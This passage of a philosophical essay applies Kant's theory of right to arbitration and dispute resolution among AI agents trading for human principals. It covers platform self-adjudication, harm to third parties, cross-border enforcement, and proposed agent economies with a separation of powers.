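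The firms do have something to transfer, however. The seller may forgive the $600, and the buyer may pay it even if it doesn't owe it. As Ripstein notes, the state pursues a private claim only if its holder chooses to bring it. If each firm may give up the whole sum, each may also agree to give up whatever part of it a third person decides. This explains why arbitration suits disputes over the parties' own money, but not why a bailiff may collect the award from a buyer that has changed its mind.

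Public law can explain that. Ripstein argues that if a public authority, acting in everyone's name, gives people the power to take over unowned fields, a person who uses that power also acts in everyone's name. Ripstein does not apply this argument to arbitrators, but the same reasoning works for them. Congress made the Federal Arbitration Act for the whole country, and the Act lets two firms appoint somebody whose decision the courts will enforce. The arbitrator's position is then much like the juror's, since public law created the role and the parties only chose who would fill it.

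This reply is convincing for two firms with $600 in dispute, but less so when the arbitrator gets the law wrong. Under *Hall Street*, an honest mistake of this kind can stand, so officers may collect money on a reading of Ohio's law that every judge in Ohio would reject. Kant could accept some of this, because the highest court's mistakes stand too. But a later court or the legislature can correct a court's published mistakes, while an arbitrator's mistakes usually stay private. When one ruling governs thousands of orders, legislatures could require the arbitrator to publish it, or let courts review it on points of law.

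The reply also assumes that the state acts in everyone's name. Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, thinks Kant took his explanation of this from Hobbes. On this reading, the state represents its subjects, so when it gives them a law, they give it to themselves. But most people never appointed their government in any ordinary sense. Elijah thinks Kant fills this gap with "noumenal" consent, which people do not give by voting or signing anything. Elijah rejects this solution and argues that people's control over their government should replace noumenal consent.

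If Elijah is right, an arbitrator's authority depends partly on whether citizens can change the arbitration law, as Americans can, at least in principle. An arbitrator under a dictatorship would be using the dictator's power, however fair the award, because the dictator's subjects can't change the law.

Elijah compares political authority to being born with a subscription to an awful network provider that is very hard to cancel. Arbitration seems much better in this respect, since two firms can choose their arbitrator and switch to another next year. But an arbitrator whom any party can dismiss cannot decide a case against a party that doesn't want a judge.

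### A platform that writes the rules, judges and pays

A marketplace for AI agents might define "defective" itself, have its own software decide complaints, and pay the winner from money it holds. Kant calls a government despotic if it both makes the law and carries it out, and he says that neither the lawmaker nor the ruler should act as judge. Good intentions don't excuse the arrangement, because he thinks the most despotic government is one that cares for its citizens as if they were children.

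Kant's reason for separating powers applies even to honest platforms, because an honest judge who changes the rule to suit the case is still not applying law. People often defend the separation of powers instead as a way to prevent abuse, a view that Ripstein associates with Montesquieu. If that were the only reason for it, a platform with honest staff and good audits could do without it.

Suppose the platform's rules don't mention cropped boxes when the buyer complains. The platform then adds a rule that counts them as defective, and refunds the $600 the next day. The new rule may be a good one for future orders, but it did not exist when the seller delivered the images. A court might also have found for the buyer, but it would have had to justify that result from the contract and existing law, whereas the platform could simply change its own rules.

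If the platform is just a private association and there are ten similar marketplaces, the seller seems to have no complaint. It agreed to rules that the platform could change, and it can leave. But if nearly every buyer's agent uses this platform, the seller can't realistically avoid it, and its position is closer to that of someone born under a government.

If the platform's power to judge comes from public law, public law can also limit it. Domain name disputes already work this way, since the loser can go to court before the registration company transfers the name. A platform could meet most of Kant's demand by applying the rules in force when the agents placed the order and letting the loser take the case to an independent arbitrator or a court before any money moves. It could still handle simple complaints itself, and most losers would probably accept the result.

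### A bargain that harms a neighbour

Suppose two farms' AI agents agree that the first farm will pump groundwater and sell it to the second for $600. The first farm delivers the water, and a neighbour's well runs dry. The second farm then refuses to pay because the water is too salty. An arbitrator can decide whether the second farm owes the $600, but the contract gives him no power to decide whether the first farm wronged the neighbour by pumping.

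Kant cites the old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person who consents. The maxim limits the complaints the farms can make against each other, but it gives them no defence against the neighbour, who did not consent. A court would not normally treat the award as settling her rights, so she could sue even if the arbitrator had written that the pumping harmed nobody.

Public law could also give the arbitrator power over her, but then it would matter who had chosen him. If a legislature made her accept the ruling of someone the two farms had picked and paid, it would subject her to their private will. If the public appointed him and he had to hear her side, he would be a public judge, even if he were still called an arbitrator.

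Fast enforcement can leave the neighbour worse off. Software may release the $600 within minutes of the award, and the first farm may have spent it before she notices her well is dry. Other harms, like the $12 overcharges, are too small for anyone to sue over, and neither farm has any reason to mention them to their arbitrator. A public regulator could act for everyone affected.

### When states will not enforce each other's awards

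Most states have promised to enforce foreign arbitral awards under the New York Convention, but some have not joined. Suppose a port authority's agent in one country buys weather forecasts from a company's agent in another, a dispute over $2 million follows, and neither country's courts will enforce an award made in the other. The principals can still name an arbitrator and deposit money in a third country whose courts will enforce the award against it. Each depends on the other's good will for anything above the deposit. Both principals live under law at home, but their states have no common judge.

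For disputes between states, Kant proposes a permanent congress in §61. Any neighbouring state may join it, and the members may dissolve it at any time. He contrasts it with the United States, whose constitution makes the union indissoluble. His model is the assembly of the States-General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century. He writes that most European courts and even the smallest republics took their complaints about one another's hostilities there, as if Europe were a single federation that they had accepted as "Umpire".

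The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, who proposed a European peace plan before Kant, wanted an international court of arbitration backed by an army. Kant's congress has no army, and he admits that the practice at The Hague did not last and says that the law of nations afterwards "survived only in books".

Kant had already proposed something similar in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, a league that would protect its members' freedom and prevent war without subjecting them to common laws or to force. He thinks that reason requires a world republic but that states do not want one, so he proposes the league as its "negative surrogate".

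Kant holds that one person may force another into a rightful condition, but that a state may not do the same to its neighbour, because states already have a legal constitution at home and have therefore outgrown this kind of compulsion. Kleingeld explains in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that two people in a state of nature have no public law to lose, so even a bad state is an improvement by Kant's standard. But a powerful state that forced its neighbours into a union could destroy laws that their citizens had made for themselves. Kleingeld thinks Kant's restriction protects even the people of a dictatorship, who may want to get rid of their dictator without wanting to join a foreign power's union.

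Scholars disagree about whether the league is Kant's final answer. Capps and Rivers read him as proposing a loose confederation with no power to coerce its members, and they think this is the proper form for law among states. Kleingeld reads the league as a step towards a world federation that could enforce its laws, if every state joined willingly. She points out that in §61 Kant calls all rights among states provisional until there is a universal union like the one that turns a people into a state, which is hard to explain if his goal is a league without force. But Kant also says there that nobody could govern a union spread over so much of the earth, and concludes that people can only approach perpetual peace. That supports Capps and Rivers, at least about what is achievable.

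On either reading, the governments of the port and the company should set up a joint claims commission, and neither government may force the other to take part. The readings differ if the commission awards the company $2 million and the port's government withdraws the next day. On Capps and Rivers's reading, the commission could have been a complete institution that one member then betrayed. On Kleingeld's, it was unfinished because the company's claim was still provisional, and the two governments should have worked towards giving the commission power to collect. Kleingeld's reading seems better here, since the company has a ruling but still no assurance of being paid.

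Kant accepts voluntary arbitration between states because compulsion could override the laws of a self-governing people. That reason does not extend to firms. A firm's internal rules are not laws of that kind, so a court can make the firm answer a claim without overriding a people's laws.

Chaffer and colleagues suggest another way to enforce a ruling against a principal whose own courts protect it. They want to attach rulings to an AI agent through an identity credential that its owner cannot transfer, so that the rulings follow the agent between platforms and countries. Foreign marketplaces could then refuse to deal with the port's agent until the port paid. This might well work against a port that needs those marketplaces. But each marketplace would have to decide whose rulings to honour. Chaffer and colleagues want to preserve "plural sources of authority", so two bodies could attach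 opposite rulings to the same agent.

### Can agents have their own separation of powers?

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose building the missing institutions into the software. In their design for an economy on a public blockchain, AI agents make the rules by debate and vote, software carries them out, and humans judge. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. Every agent has a human principal, who receives its rewards and penalties.

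The agents can make only some of the rules, such as budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. For example, they could vote to accept any set of images with at most 5% defective labels. They cannot change the founding contracts, which "foundation principals" put in place, or the voting quorums, the minimum deposits and the formula for calculating reputations. Only humans can change these, and they do it through the branch that judges. Ruan and Zhang describe the three branches as isolated from one another, but the humans who judge also control the most basic part of the law, whereas Kant wanted to separate the powers to judge and to make law.

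Ruan and Zhang also write that checking every proposal makes unconstitutional rules impossible. A program can reject a rule that breaks a spending limit. But their constitution also contains a mandate for the economy, and somebody has to judge whether a proposed rule fits the mandate, just as somebody had to judge whether a cropped box was defective.

When agents plan, carry out and evaluate their own work, outsiders can't tell which rules they are following. The design does solve this problem by putting the rules on a public blockchain, where anyone can read them. Both firms could read the definition of "defective" before they traded, though it might still favour one side.

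Ruan and Zhang pre-registered an experiment to test the design, recording their plan in advance. In it, 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources and produce things together. The experiment examines whether they divide up the work, govern themselves by their own rules and stay aligned with their principals' goals. It can provide evidence that the institutions work, but not that anyone who rejected the founding contracts would have to obey those institutions.

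Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a larger plan with the same three powers, more than sixty specialised institutions and a digital token. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a body that makes its decisions through software. Ruan follows an imaginary cross-border payment from the client's request to the final settlement. The example shows how the parts should fit together, but it is not a trial with real clients.

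Ruan concedes that the plan needs more theory about when decisions made through such an organisation can command every participant's agreement. For Kant that is the central question, and having three branches does not answer it. Both designs come from the NetX Foundation, which can copy the structure of a republic but so far represents only itself and whoever signs up.

Rejecting these designs only because a few people wrote the first rules would be unfair. Kant expected states to begin in force, and did not expect their founders to let the people write the constitution, but he required rulers to reform such states over time until they fitted the idea of government by the people. The founders of an agent economy could likewise gradually give its members more control over the founding contracts. Even then, the members would be making law only for themselves, so the neighbour with the dry well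 would still need a court. The founders could give her one much sooner by putting the whole system under the law of an existing state, which already has a legislature, judges and bailiffs.
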